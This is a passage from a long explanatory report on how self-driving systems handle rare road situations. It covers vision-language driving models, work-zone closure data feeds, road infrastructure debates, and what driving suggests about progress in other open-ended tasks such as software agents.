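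The first column overstates the disagreement, because a scene fails if any one of its four stated actions doesn't match. Between 50% and 77% of individual stated actions matched. If each action matches 77% of the time, independently of the others, all four will match in only 35% of scenes. Misreading of the text explains little of the gap, since the method scored 0.99 out of 1 on English paraphrases, though real explanations are probably messier than those paraphrases.

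For eight of the ten models, the stated actions were usually better than the path. Wagner and colleagues describe these models as good planners trapped behind bad decoders. If that is right, the models already have much of the knowledge needed for rare scenes, and the fault is in the part that converts it into movement. In the San Antonio flood, the car similarly detected the water and drove in anyway, although Waymo hasn't said that a VLM played any part.

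However, the comparison is with a poor path. Scores around 4 are typical of driving that is safe but ignores the instruction. The researchers also tuned the mathematical car on 500 scenes from the same dataset, while the models were not trained on those roads, so some of the gain may come from the tuning. The score only partly predicts performance in a reactive simulator. The correlation is 0.59, which means the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

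NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models were the exceptions, and they were also the best drivers in the table. When their paths differed from their stated intentions, the paths were usually better. This is awkward for NVIDIA's approach, because the company trained an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1, to make its words and path agree, and reported a 37% improvement in consistency by its own measure.

Wagner and colleagues also tried removing the reasoning. They kept the decoder from seeing the text in the two Alpamayo models and stopped AutoVLA from writing any. All three scored slightly better without it, by 0.04 to 0.16 points, and only OneVL got slightly worse. When they made the Alpamayo models write nonsense, the paths got only moderately worse. The decoders were apparently working mostly from the images.

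So the written reasoning can't be why most of these models beat older driving networks in the same test. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06, against 3.52 for the best network that doesn't reason in words, and it kept that lead with its reasoning hidden. The gap could come from better training data, or from general knowledge that the network learned in pretraining and uses without writing it down. Training on explanations might also improve a network that doesn't use its own explanations when driving, which would reconcile this result with the gains NVIDIA reported.

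A sentence such as "slowing for the work zone" in a car's log would give crash investigators weak evidence of why the car acted as it did, or even that it slowed down.

### Answers that don't depend on the picture

A model can also give a sensible answer about a road without using the image. The wording of "Should the driver slow down in the fog?" is almost enough to answer it. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six openly available VLMs with 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 road images. On questions about bad weather, the best models were right about 76% to 78% of the time. The researchers then investigated what explained such scores.

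Researchers used software to add fog, rain or snow to clear-weather scenes while keeping everything else the same. On average, the vision-language models changed their answers in only 29% of cases. Many answers should stay the same in any weather, so the unchanged ones weren't all mistakes, but Moondream, the smallest model, changed only 13% of its answers. It got only 37% of the questions about clear days right, because it tended to recommend bad-weather precautions whatever the picture showed.

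Rewording a question rarely changed a model's answer, but when asked whether something was *not* necessary, five of the six models did about as well as a coin toss or worse. Recognising what was in a scene didn't guarantee good judgement about it. Two models each identified what was in a junction about 87% of the time, but one answered 81% of questions about hazards there correctly and the other only 57%.

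DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that VLMs gave plausible driving answers even when the image was missing. Gangisetty and colleagues later replaced the image with a blank one, and the models often still gave confident driving advice, though they sometimes refused. These results are a serious reason to doubt high scores on such tests. However, the main test in the Gangisetty study required yes-or-no answers, so part of the models' confidence came from the format.

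*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, the option to abstain on 2,991 questions after removing the images that contained the answers. The model abstained on 2,884 of them, or 96%. A self-driving car needs to recognize when it lacks enough information so that it can stop or ask a person, though a missing image is much easier to notice than a misleading one.

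The test questions may also be flawed. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper on a Chinese driving model, argues that many reference answers in existing driving benchmarks can't be worked out from the image. Some benchmarks also reward answers for using the same words as the reference. Such tests can give quite high scores to a model that ignores the image and may penalize one that examines it carefully.

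The six models Gangisetty and colleagues tested are small (2 to 8 billion parameters), and none had extra training on driving questions. Waymo's teacher networks are presumably much larger, so this is weak evidence of how well those networks use visual input. But the results do show why developers need to test how a VLM responds when only one detail of a scene changes.

### Generating the scenes that nobody has recorded

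General knowledge can also help developers simulate rare situations. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial driving scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Most driving simulators learn only from the developer's own road data, so they are unlikely to produce situations its fleet hasn't encountered. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur.

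Ordinary video contains no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to produce matching lidar readings. Engineers can change what the Waymo does in a scene, to find out whether it could safely have kept going instead of giving way. They can also rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users, or describe in words the weather, time of day or whole new scene they want. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

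The dashcam feature may matter most for the long tail. Generating scenes from descriptions mostly covers events that engineers can imagine, such as an encounter with an elephant, while millions of other drivers' dashcams record events that nobody at Waymo imagined. But those recordings are biased, because people tend to share the dramatic ones, and the failures that led to Waymo's recalls looked undramatic. The examples in Waymo's announcement don't include a closed freeway lane.

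A generated scene also has to show realistically what happens next. If simulated floodwater looks real but a simulated car can drive through any depth of it, the driving software will learn that deep water is safe. Waymo says its model stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, but the announcement doesn't report whether practice in these scenes improved its cars' handling of real ones. A fair test would train one copy of the driving software with the generated scenes and one without, then run both on real recordings of rare events that weren't used to train either copy.

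### Borrowed knowledge, or a concession

Sceptics can reasonably see all this as a concession that narrow driving software has reached its limit and needs something general to direct it. Waymo has more driverless miles than anyone else, yet it turned to a general model for situations it describes as "far outside its standard training data". Fu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large language models could be considered an early version of AGI. Yu and colleagues want reasoning to become the car's "cognitive core", which would understand and coordinate the other parts.

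A driving system can use some general knowledge without being generally intelligent. Waymo's VLM only sends hints to other networks, which decide where the car goes. Much of the general knowledge is used in the data centre, where large models train smaller ones, search the logs and generate scenes. The car carries only a reduced copy. In SteerVLA's simulator tests, each of its two networks started from a VLM with about one billion parameters, which would do most office work poorly.

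Much of the disagreement is about whether to call the model that supplies the knowledge generally intelligent, which crash records can't settle. The sceptics' argument depends on the claim that common sense comes only with general intelligence. A safe car that relies on Gemini is consistent with that claim if Gemini has general intelligence. Otherwise, the car is evidence that a machine can have enough common sense for the road without general intelligence.

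It is easier to test how much generality the car itself needs. Waymo could take rare scenes that it had kept out of training and run them with no VLM, with the small student and with the large teacher. If the student did as well as the teacher, a narrow system with some knowledge from the teacher would be enough. If only the teacher handled the scenes well, the car would need to carry a much more general system or call on one remotely, as it now calls on people. *Alpamayo-R1* gives the sceptics some support, because its results improved consistently as NVIDIA scaled the model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. But larger networks also tend to be better at ordinary driving, so the trend alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from general knowledge or from driving skill.

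## Changing roads and worksites to remove surprises

Remote staff and vision-language models both help a self-driving car understand the road. Another approach is to make the road easier to understand, for instance by having a road crew tell the fleet in advance which lane it will close. Andrew Ng argued for this early on, while he was running AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu.

### Ng's proposal and Brooks's objection

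Ng and his colleague Yuanqing Lin wrote in a 2016 Wired essay that no self-driving car of the time could reliably follow a construction worker's hand gestures. They wanted crews to carry wireless beacons or use apps that send instructions to cars, and contractors to file their plans in advance. Highways Magazine also quotes their view that emergency vehicles need a way to signal to cars besides sirens and flashing lights. They proposed starting with a few shuttle routes and expanding to whole cities.

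Despite its title, the essay *Self-Driving Cars Won't Work Until We Change Our Roads—And Attitudes* proposed only "modest" changes. Brad Templeton, who once advised Google's self-driving project, noted in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* that the media had read the essay as stronger than it was.

By 2018 Ng was working with Drive.ai, a start-up about to open a shuttle service in Frisco, Texas. Ng wrote in *Self-driving cars are here* that no team had a realistic plan for reading a construction worker's gestures, so Drive.ai would run only in a small area where crews could contact the people managing the cars in some other way. The company painted its cars bright orange and fitted them with panels to show pedestrians what the cars were about to do. Apple bought Drive.ai in 2019 as the start-up was closing, so the service never tested the idea at scale.

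Ng also asked the public to be "lawful" and "considerate". When a reporter from The Verge asked about a pedestrian on a pogo stick, he said it would be better to ask people to behave considerately than to build AI for that case. Brooks pretended not to believe that Ng had said this and attributed it to a "Professor Confused" in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He wrote that if governments could persuade everybody to behave lawfully, they could end drunk driving and save thousands of lives without any self-driving cars. Marcus told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Ng was moving the goalposts, and that a car safe only when kept apart from people would be a train. Ng replied that people had already learned to stay off railway tracks and to drive carefully near school buses.

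Brooks objected to making bystanders responsible for the cars' safety, but he is more in favor than Ng of changing the roads. *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023) lists the infrastructure that earlier kinds of transport required, including Roman roads, canals, railways, paved roads, airports and air traffic control. Brooks thinks self-driving cars could have arrived much sooner if developers had not tried to put everything on board. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he adds that everybody shared the earlier infrastructure.

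The comparison with railways is imperfect because countries that wanted trains had to build rails, whereas Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles on roads that nobody had rebuilt for them. Road agencies therefore have little reason to hurry.

### What road agencies publish, and how accurate it is

The most developed version of Ng's idea in the United States is the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format in which road agencies publish their closures. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*, the format is meant to bring closure data into vehicles, whether a person or an automated system is driving. Without a common format, a carmaker or map company has to write separate software for every agency.

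A typical entry gives the road, the start and end of the closure and the effect on lanes. OHGO's *Work Zone Documentation*, which describes Ohio's feed, also lists separate flags for whether a person or device has confirmed that work has started or ended. Most entries begin as plans, so an unconfirmed closure may not have happened, for example because rain kept the crew at home.

The federal list of publishers has 25 names, 20 of them state agencies. It doesn't include the state transport departments of Arizona and California, which run the freeways where Waymo's cars went wrong. Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and the Bay Area's Metropolitan Transportation Commission are on the list. 511 SF Bay's *511 Data Exchange Specification* (2024) includes work zones in the region's public traffic data. Arizona and California also announce planned freeway closures on their own websites, so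 their departments' absence from the list doesn't mean the information was unavailable.

The programme has been cheap. In 2021 the federal department awarded $2.37 million to 13 projects, about $182,000 each. Engineering bodies are now taking over the work and turning the format into a formal standard.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. Knickerbocker, Ravichandra-Mouli and Bogati (2024), in *Guidance for Incorporating Work Zone Data within Traffic Management Operations*, compared official work zone data with arrow boards, the trailers with a lit arrow that tell drivers to change lanes. Some boards now report their position and when a crew switches them on. They counted 498,358 activations in 18 states between January 2023 and August 2024, and checked those in three states against the state's own feed. In Iowa 31.1% of activations were near a work zone in the feed, in Wisconsin 11.3%,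 and in Colorado, whose feed was experimental, 1.2%.

These shares understate the feeds' coverage, because some boards were probably switched on in a depot or on a local street. Across the 18 states, 38% of activations were more than 50 feet from any road. If the same was true in Iowa, leaving out those activations would raise its share to about half, so the feed would still have missed many real closures.

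The entries that did match were often late. In Iowa, for work zones the state had marked as verified, arrow boards came on an average of 290 minutes before the reported start time and stood an average of 0.99 miles before the reported location. The gaps were smaller for zones with only estimated details, at 139 minutes and 0.51 miles. One possible reason is that staff sometimes enter the time they confirmed a closure, not the time it began. A few very bad entries may also have raised the averages. Still, a car travelling at 65 mph covers 0.99 miles in 55 seconds, so a car that relied on such an entry could reach the arrow board almost a minute before it expected any roadworks.

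### Devices that report for themselves

Much of the delay comes from people typing in closure reports. Iowa DOT's *Smart Arrow Board Deployment Plan* (2019) notes that staff have to fit reporting closures around their other duties and that operations staff never hear about some closures. *Developing a Research-Grade Iowa Work Zone Database*, from CTRE, a research centre at Iowa State University, explains that forms work well for planned closures but poorly for recording where and when crews actually close lanes.

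A smart arrow board uses a GPS unit and a mobile modem to continuously send its position and whether it is on, so no one has to report them on a form. Iowa drew up rules requiring such boards on interstate projects by 2021 and on all state highway projects by 2022, according to the National Operations Center of Excellence's *Iowa's Comprehensive Work Zone Program*. Connected cones and barrels work the same way, and a few along a closure can show where it begins and ends.

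ENTERPRISE (2020), a research partnership of road agencies, evaluated the boards in Minnesota and Iowa and concluded that they helped travellers and traffic controllers by showing where lanes were closed, but its summary reports no change in crashes.

Police cars and fire engines can broadcast too. The simplest systems detect when the crew switches on the emergency lights and send the vehicle's position to a server, which passes it to navigation apps. Others use short-range radio to reach nearby cars directly. Direct radio between ordinary cars is slow to become useful because both cars need the equipment. If one car in ten has it, only one pair in a hundred can exchange a warning. A robotaxi company can avoid this problem by equipping its whole fleet at once, after which only the cone or police car needs a transmitter.

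On Interstate 280, where a Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars holding traffic back, the message would have had to state that the officers were running a traffic break and that nobody should pass. The cars' position alone would not have been enough, because the software could presumably already detect it. Someone in the patrol car would have had to press a button, or the software would have had to recognise the weaving.

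### One night closure, from the plan to the car

Suppose a contractor wants to repave a mile of northbound freeway and plans to close the two right-hand lanes from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The information can go wrong at every step on its way to a driverless car:

1. The contractor files the plan with the state a week ahead. A mistake here, such as "southbound" for "northbound", will pass through every later step. A crew doing a quick repair may not file anything.
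2. Staff enter the plan in the state's system, and the state publishes it. If rain postpones the job and nobody corrects the entry, the feed shows a closure on an open road. Knickerbocker and her co-authors describe such phantom work zones as common on public traffic websites.
3. The crew sets up at 9.15 p.m. because traffic is light. Until a person or an arrow board reports the change, the feed shows an open road for 45 minutes with workers on it. The board may be an old one without a modem.
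4. The robotaxi company matches the closure to its own HD map. GPS can put an arrow board on a slip road instead of the freeway beside it. In the 18-state data, 13% of boards could not be tied to a single road even with a search radius of only 25 feet. The company also has to work out which two lanes "right-hand" means where an exit lane joins.
5. The car receives the update and uses it. A car already on the road may have lost its connection. Its planner may also have the closure on its map and still give another hazard priority.
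6. The paving overruns and the crew stays until 6 a.m., but the entry expires at 5. This may be the most dangerous mistake, because the company's map now shows an open lane with people working in it.

If each of the six steps goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six go right for only 74% of closures. At 99% per step, all six go right for 94%. (The 95% and 99% rates are invented.) Missing a real closure is worse than reporting a false one, because it may put a car among workers instead of sending it on a detour of a few minutes. A company should therefore let the feed close lanes on its map but never let it reopen a lane that the car can see is coned off.

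### What such data could have prevented in 2026

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway areas 13 times in the spring of 2026 and 11 times in the autumn. The six spring entries in Phoenix are the clearest cases that advance data could have prevented, because Waymo's filing with NHTSA shows that they involved planned ramp closures. A closed ramp is easy to handle in advance because the routing software can avoid it, so the car never has to read the sign. The entries happened on 11 and 19 April, both weekend dates, and Arizona's transport department regularly announces its weekend freeway closures days ahead. Waymo could have kept the cars out by copying those notices into its map, without any national standard or connected cones.

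The seven entries in the Bay Area on 18 May are harder cases. The freeway was open, so the data would have had to give the correct lane, mile and hours, and the Iowa feed was weakest on those details. If the planner gave another hazard priority over the cones, it might also have given that hazard priority over a map entry.

Waymo's June repair already included better identification of planned work zones, yet its cars still drove into closed zones in the autumn. Either those closures were missing from Waymo's lists, or the lists had the wrong place or time, or the cars had the correct information and drove in anyway. Waymo has not said which, and California's DMV would need to know before it could judge whether better data would fix the problem.

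No closure list could have covered the traffic break on Interstate 280, which nobody had planned.

### Lane lines, emergency boundaries and wired roads

Some changes to the road need no data link. The 2023 edition of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal rulebook for American signs and road markings, was the first to include a part on automated vehicles. It recommends lane lines six inches wide on freeways, where four inches had been common, and dotted lines that continue the edge line past an exit so that a camera doesn't follow the wrong line. It also recommends continuous markings where a work zone begins, and electronic signs that refresh fast enough that cameras don't capture them partly blank.

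These are recommendations, and states apply them mostly as they repaint. They are the only measure here with a well-established effect on crashes, though the effect is on human drivers. The Federal Highway Administration credits wider edge lines with reducing fatal and injury crashes, excluding those at junctions, by up to 37% on rural two-lane roads and 22% on rural freeways. The markings help a car stay in its lane, which driverless cars already do well, but they do little for a car that has misread a closure.

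California has tried a different kind of message, a boundary on a map. Under a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, an emergency official can send one to a robotaxi company, which must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The provision took effect on 1 July 2026. It suits the large, slow emergencies that have caused trouble in San Francisco, such as a substation fire or a crowd leaving a firework display, because the car doesn't have to understand the event. It is less suited to the first minutes of an incident, when the people who could draw the boundary are busy. It is also of little use to cars already stuck in traffic, as Waymos were at the Fourth of July fireworks after the provision took effect. No figures seem to exist yet on how often officials have sent such messages or how quickly cars responded.

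Michigan and China have gone furthest in equipping the road itself. In Michigan, a company called Cavnue, whose backers include Waymo's parent Alphabet, is working with the state on a connected corridor along Interstate 94 between Detroit and Ann Arbor. Software combines data from cameras and other sensors on roadside poles and warns vehicles of hazards ahead, such as a stopped lorry that a bend hides from a car's own sensors. The plan covers about 40 miles, and a pilot stretch of about three miles opened in 2024. Neither Cavnue nor the state seems to have published evidence of fewer crashes.

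China's programme, which officials call "vehicle-road-cloud integration", is much larger. In 2024 the government named 20 cities or groups of cities as pilots, to run until 2026. Roadside units watch junctions and send cars information about signal timings and hidden road users, while a city-wide platform collects the data. A tender in Beijing that year put the cost at about 9.9 billion yuan for roughly 6,000 junctions, or about 1.6 million yuan (about $230,000) each, including the shared systems. That is more per junction than the average American grant for an entire work-zone feed. The programme so far is evidence that a determined government can build such a network, but comparable before-and-after crash figures for the pilot cities are hard to find, so it is not yet clear how many crashes it prevents.

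### Who pays, and what cars learn to trust

Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas, points out in KEDT's report that fuel taxes pay for most road building and maintenance in the United States. Robotaxis are mostly electric and drive many of their miles empty. Texas charges electric vehicles a flat $200 a year, or about 1.5 cents a mile for someone who drives 13,000 miles. A robotaxi that drives 1,000 miles a week would pay about 0.4 cents a mile. Kockelman wants a charge based on miles driven, and some of that money could reasonably go toward data that robotaxis use.

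Companies can also contribute data, as Waymo already does by telling Austin about potholes and road conditions. It could do the same for closures, since a car that encounters cones at an unlisted closure has more accurate information than the state's feed. The first car to reach a closure could then warn the rest of the fleet within seconds. This works only if that car recognises the closure or staff notice that it has driven into one. On 18 May, seven cars drove into a closure.

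Coverage will stay uneven because the states that publish feeds do so voluntarily, and a small town that digs up a street may have no staff to handle the data. A company could restrict its cars to places with good data, but that would further limit their operational design domain.

A more worrying objection is that cars may rely on the feed and become worse at detecting closures themselves. Suppose 2% of freeway stretches have a closure on a given night. If the feed lists only 30% of closures, a stretch with no entry still has a 1.4% chance of one, so the missing entry offers little reassurance. If the feed lists 95%, the chance falls to 0.1%, and a planner that uses this estimate will drive much less cautiously past ambiguous cones. The remaining gaps therefore become more dangerous for a car that relies on the feed as the feed improves. Training can also create this reliance. If every closure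 in the training data comes with a map entry, a network can learn to respond to the entry and largely ignore the cones. Developers can counter this by hiding the entry in many training examples and by testing the cars on closures that the feed leaves out.

Human drivers have a similar problem with false alarms. Drivers who get warnings about empty roadworks learn to ignore later warnings, which is why Knickerbocker and her colleagues stress accurate data.

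The best justification for the cost of these changes is that they would help human drivers too. One night in April 2024, a Waymo returning to its depot drove into a coned-off area at a ramp to Highway 101 in San Francisco. Five more Waymos and several human drivers followed it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo said the first car had no other route because it was not yet allowed on the freeway without a person at the wheel. Closure data in everyone's navigation app might have sent all of them another way. Most drivers on American roads are people, so they would get most of the benefit from accurate closure data, even if robotaxi companies were the ones that pushed agencies to provide it.

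### How much of the long tail this can remove

What such measures can remove depends on whether anybody knew about a situation before the car arrived, and for how long.

| Situation | Who knew beforehand | How long beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd at a firework display | The city | Months |
| Planned ramp closure | The contractor and the state | Days |
| Dark traffic lights after a power cut | The utility, and the first cars to reach them | Minutes |
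| Flooded crossing | A water sensor, if there is one | Minutes |
| Traffic break on a freeway | The officers | Seconds |
| Mattress in the lane | Perhaps the driver who lost it | Seconds |
| Woman thrown into a robotaxi's lane | Nobody | None |

The situations in the upper rows are among the most common that confuse driverless cars, so good data could remove a substantial share of the awkward events a fleet meets without any advance in AI. It would remove a much smaller share of the different kinds of event, because nobody keeps a list of badly towed pickups or of farmers about to drive cattle across a lane. If thousands of rare kinds like these make up most of the tail, as in the harder of Koopman's two imaginary cases, the tail would be almost as long as before.

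Data also can't fix a failure when the car already had the information. For example, a school bus that broadcast the position of its stop arm would have given Waymo's cars no new information. At the San Antonio flood, an early warning could have routed the car down another street, but once the car reached the water, its software still had to decide to stop.

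## What driving shows about other open-ended tasks

An open-ended task is one whose situations nobody can list in advance. Driving is one of the first such tasks that software does for the public with nobody at the controls, so forecasters use it as a guide to programming, housework and medicine. Marcus, for example, wrote in 2023 that edge cases are "everywhere", and named medicine and humanoid robots. Most forecasters agree that driving took far longer than its developers promised, but they disagree about why, and each explanation leads to a different prediction about other open-ended tasks.

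### Each nine costs as much as the last

Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known explanation in October 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken a decade. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo arranged a demonstration ride for him around Palo Alto. The ride was faultless, and Karpathy thought the product was very close to ready. He called what followed a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and he thinks each further nine takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years. Demonstrations no longer impress him because they show only the first nine.

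Suppose a prototype makes a serious mistake every ten miles and its maker wants to reduce that to one every million miles. The mistakes have to become 100,000 times rarer, which is five nines, or five tenfold reductions. At two or three nines every five years, that takes between 8 and 12 years.

Karpathy offered no measurements, and the long tail suggests that the effort needed for each added nine of reliability varies. The failures left after each nine are about ten times rarer, so a fleet needs about ten times as many miles to find them. The effort stays level only if the fleet's experience grows about tenfold each time. Waymo has managed something like that, since its yearly driverless miles in Phoenix grew about 280-fold between 2020 and 2024. But in the harder of Koopman's two hypothetical cases, a billion miles of testing removes only about 1% of the failures, while gaining a nine requires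 removing 90%.

Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle situations like a stranger waving the car down a side road. Vision-language models now supply both, he said, so moving AI into a new line of work might resemble taking a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy questioned how much of this the models supply, because they are still fallible. He also thought software was in some ways harder than driving, because driving is one task among thousands and a mistake in production code can leak the records of hundreds of millions of people.

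In the same interview, Karpathy expected useful AI agents to take a decade, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026). Four months later he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This reversal weakens his forecast more than his argument about nines of reliability, because how soon an agent becomes useful depends as much on how many nines its task needs as on how much work each nine takes. A programmer can test an agent's code and throw it away if it fails, so a coding agent is useful at a success rate that would be unacceptable in a car.

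### Slow progress as evidence about AGI

Driving is also part of a long argument about when AI will transform the economy. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten things that must happen first, give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

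They call self-driving "child's play" compared with AGI, since researchers have taught even rats and goldfish to drive crudely. Yet companies had spent about $100 billion on it by 2023 without finishing. Their table lists 31 forecasts, the oldest from 1940, and 27 of them had proved too optimistic. They blame the long tail and the difficulty of getting practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, while a car has to gather experience on real roads at the speed of traffic. They add that many other important tasks share both difficulties.

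Part of this evidence is out of date. They wrote that Waymo had not reached human-level performance after 14 years, but inside its chosen areas it now has a far better injury record than human drivers. Allyn-Feuer also counts as a success his 2016 prediction that Level 4 cars would not be on the market, or near it, by 2021. Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020, so the prediction was correct only if that service was too small to count.

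Driving affects the paper's estimate less than it seems to. It bears mainly on two of the ten steps, inventing suitable algorithms (60%) and finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%). Setting both to 100% still gives only about 1.7%, because the other eight steps concern matters such as computing costs, robots, chip factories and war. So neither Waymo's earlier delays nor its success is strong evidence about the final number.

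*Self-driving car bets* gives another reason for caution about applying the lesson of driving to other tasks. Its writer had spent 10 to 20 hours looking into self-driving, but thousands thinking about transformative AI. Most people in the self-driving field thought a 30% chance of self-driving cars by July 2023 was too high, whereas the AGI researchers the writer most respects think a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033 is too low. An outsider who was wrong to ignore the experts on cars would repeat the mistake by ignoring these researchers. But the experts on cars included the executives whose predicted dates Brooks collected, and they missed nearly all of those dates, so experts can also be too optimistic about their own field.

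### Why capable systems spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of methods, the building of applications and their adoption, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Self-driving improved in a loop, much as AlphaZero did. Better software could drive on harder roads, which produced better data, which improved the software. The loop took two decades instead of a few hours because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain normal wherever mistakes have serious consequences, however capable the models are.

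Waymo's mileage fits this well. Waymo drives four million miles a week, or about 200 million a year. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo drives about one mile for every 15,000 of theirs. Its total has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, but even if its yearly mileage rose tenfold every three years, it would take more than 12 years to reach the current American total. California's freeway order also shows how this kind of limit on growth works, since a regulator removed a whole class of road from the service in a day.

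*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that a gradual start doesn't make a technology like earlier ones. Driving can't settle that dispute, because a better self-driving car doesn't help its makers design the next one, while AI that writes software may help build its successor.

### A specialised success, or a borrowed one

More optimistically, specialised systems now give half a million paid rides a week. Driving, like chess, seemed to need human-like intelligence, but a specialised system can now do it within limits. Other work that seems to demand general intelligence may turn out the same way, one occupation at a time. But each occupation would need its own fleet, data, restrictions and support staff, and driving took well over a decade. Karpathy suggested to Patel that a special-purpose system may even be harder to build than a general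 one, because it doesn't emerge from something a company is already doing at scale.

On another reading, the specialised system got this far partly by incorporating general ones, such as Google's Gemini. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer quoted by strangecosmos, said the company hoped large models would speed up its work on the long tail. If they do, the decade that driving took is a poor guide to how long the next task will take, because work on it can start with knowledge the early cars lacked. The boundary between narrow and general systems would also have moved, so a "specialised" driver would no longer mean what it did in 2017.

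The evidence for this idea is thin. On Waymo's set of rare scenes, the best system with a language model did only slightly better than the best one without, and Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 even though the company was using such a model.

### What makes driving harder or easier than other work

All these readings assume that driving resembles the other tasks, but it differs in several ways. A car may have half a second to act. Its software has to run on an onboard computer, so Waymo shrinks its large networks before installing them. The people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to take part, and nobody can undo a collision.

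Other features make driving unusually easy. A driver has one clear goal and only a few controls, for steering and speed. Governments have spent a century standardising roads, signs and drivers. Millions of people do the same task every day, and a company can record them doing it. Drago Anguelov, a Waymo research head whom strangecosmos quotes, pointed out in 2021 that some other kinds of robotics have nothing comparable. A car in trouble can usually stop, though stopping isn't always safe, as the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge showed.

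| | Driving | Software agents | Household robots | Clinical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Often under a second | Minutes to days | Seconds, usually with time to pause | Minutes to weeks, seconds in emergencies |
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a crash | Often easy | Easy for a misplaced cup, impossible for a burn | Rarely possible after treatment |
| Goal | Arrive without harm | New for each job, often vague | Different in each home | The patient's good, sometimes in dispute |
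| Possible actions | Steering and speed | Almost any command | Almost any movement of the hands | Tests, drugs, surgery, conversation |
| Surroundings | Standardised and policed | Every company's code differs | Every home differs | Regulated, but patients vary |
| Examples to learn from | Very many | Very many, and a computer can check them | Few | Many, but outcomes come late |
| Safe stop | Usually | Nearly always | Usually | Often not, because the illness continues |

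No other task in the table is easier than driving in every row. Software agents come closest, and they have progressed much faster than self-driving cars since late 2025.

### How errors add up

Most useful jobs consist of many steps. If every step has to succeed, and the steps fail independently and have the same success rate, the chance of finishing the job is that rate raised to the power of the number of steps.

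| Success on each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails nearly one in five 20-step jobs and most 100-step jobs. Raising its per-step accuracy to 99.9% would prevent most of these failures, and the ability to notice and fix mistakes helps almost as much. If the agent catches nine in ten of its errors and retries those steps with the same 99% chance of success, its failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and it finishes 98% of 20-step jobs. This works for tasks where an agent can check its work and undo its mistakes, but a car can't undo a collision.

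The table describes real agents poorly in one respect, because their failures are not independent. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on software tasks to estimate the length of task an AI model can complete with a given chance of success. In February 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50% chance on tasks that take a person 14 and a half hours, but an 80% chance only on tasks of about one hour. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 the year before were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes.

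If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of work, its 50% horizon would be ln 2 / ln 1.25, or about 3.1, times its 80% horizon. The measured ratio is more than 5 for GPT-5 and about 14 for Opus 4.6. METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, so the ratio may not really have grown, but both estimates are well above 3.1. A constant failure rate therefore can't explain the failures, and the agents must fail at some fairly short tasks while completing much longer ones.

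According to METR's rule of thumb, reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), a model that succeeds on half of a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Retrying helps only with the middle third, so it can't raise the success rate much above 67%. Waymo's failures at freeway work zones were similarly clustered.

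The exact time horizons are less reliable than the pattern. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% just by changing the tasks and test software. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human timings could move any horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they hardly affect how fast horizons double. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A small gain in ability can therefore move an 80% horizon of a few minutes most of the way to half an hour.

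### Software agents at work

Companies' own records show lower success on real work than METR's tests do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

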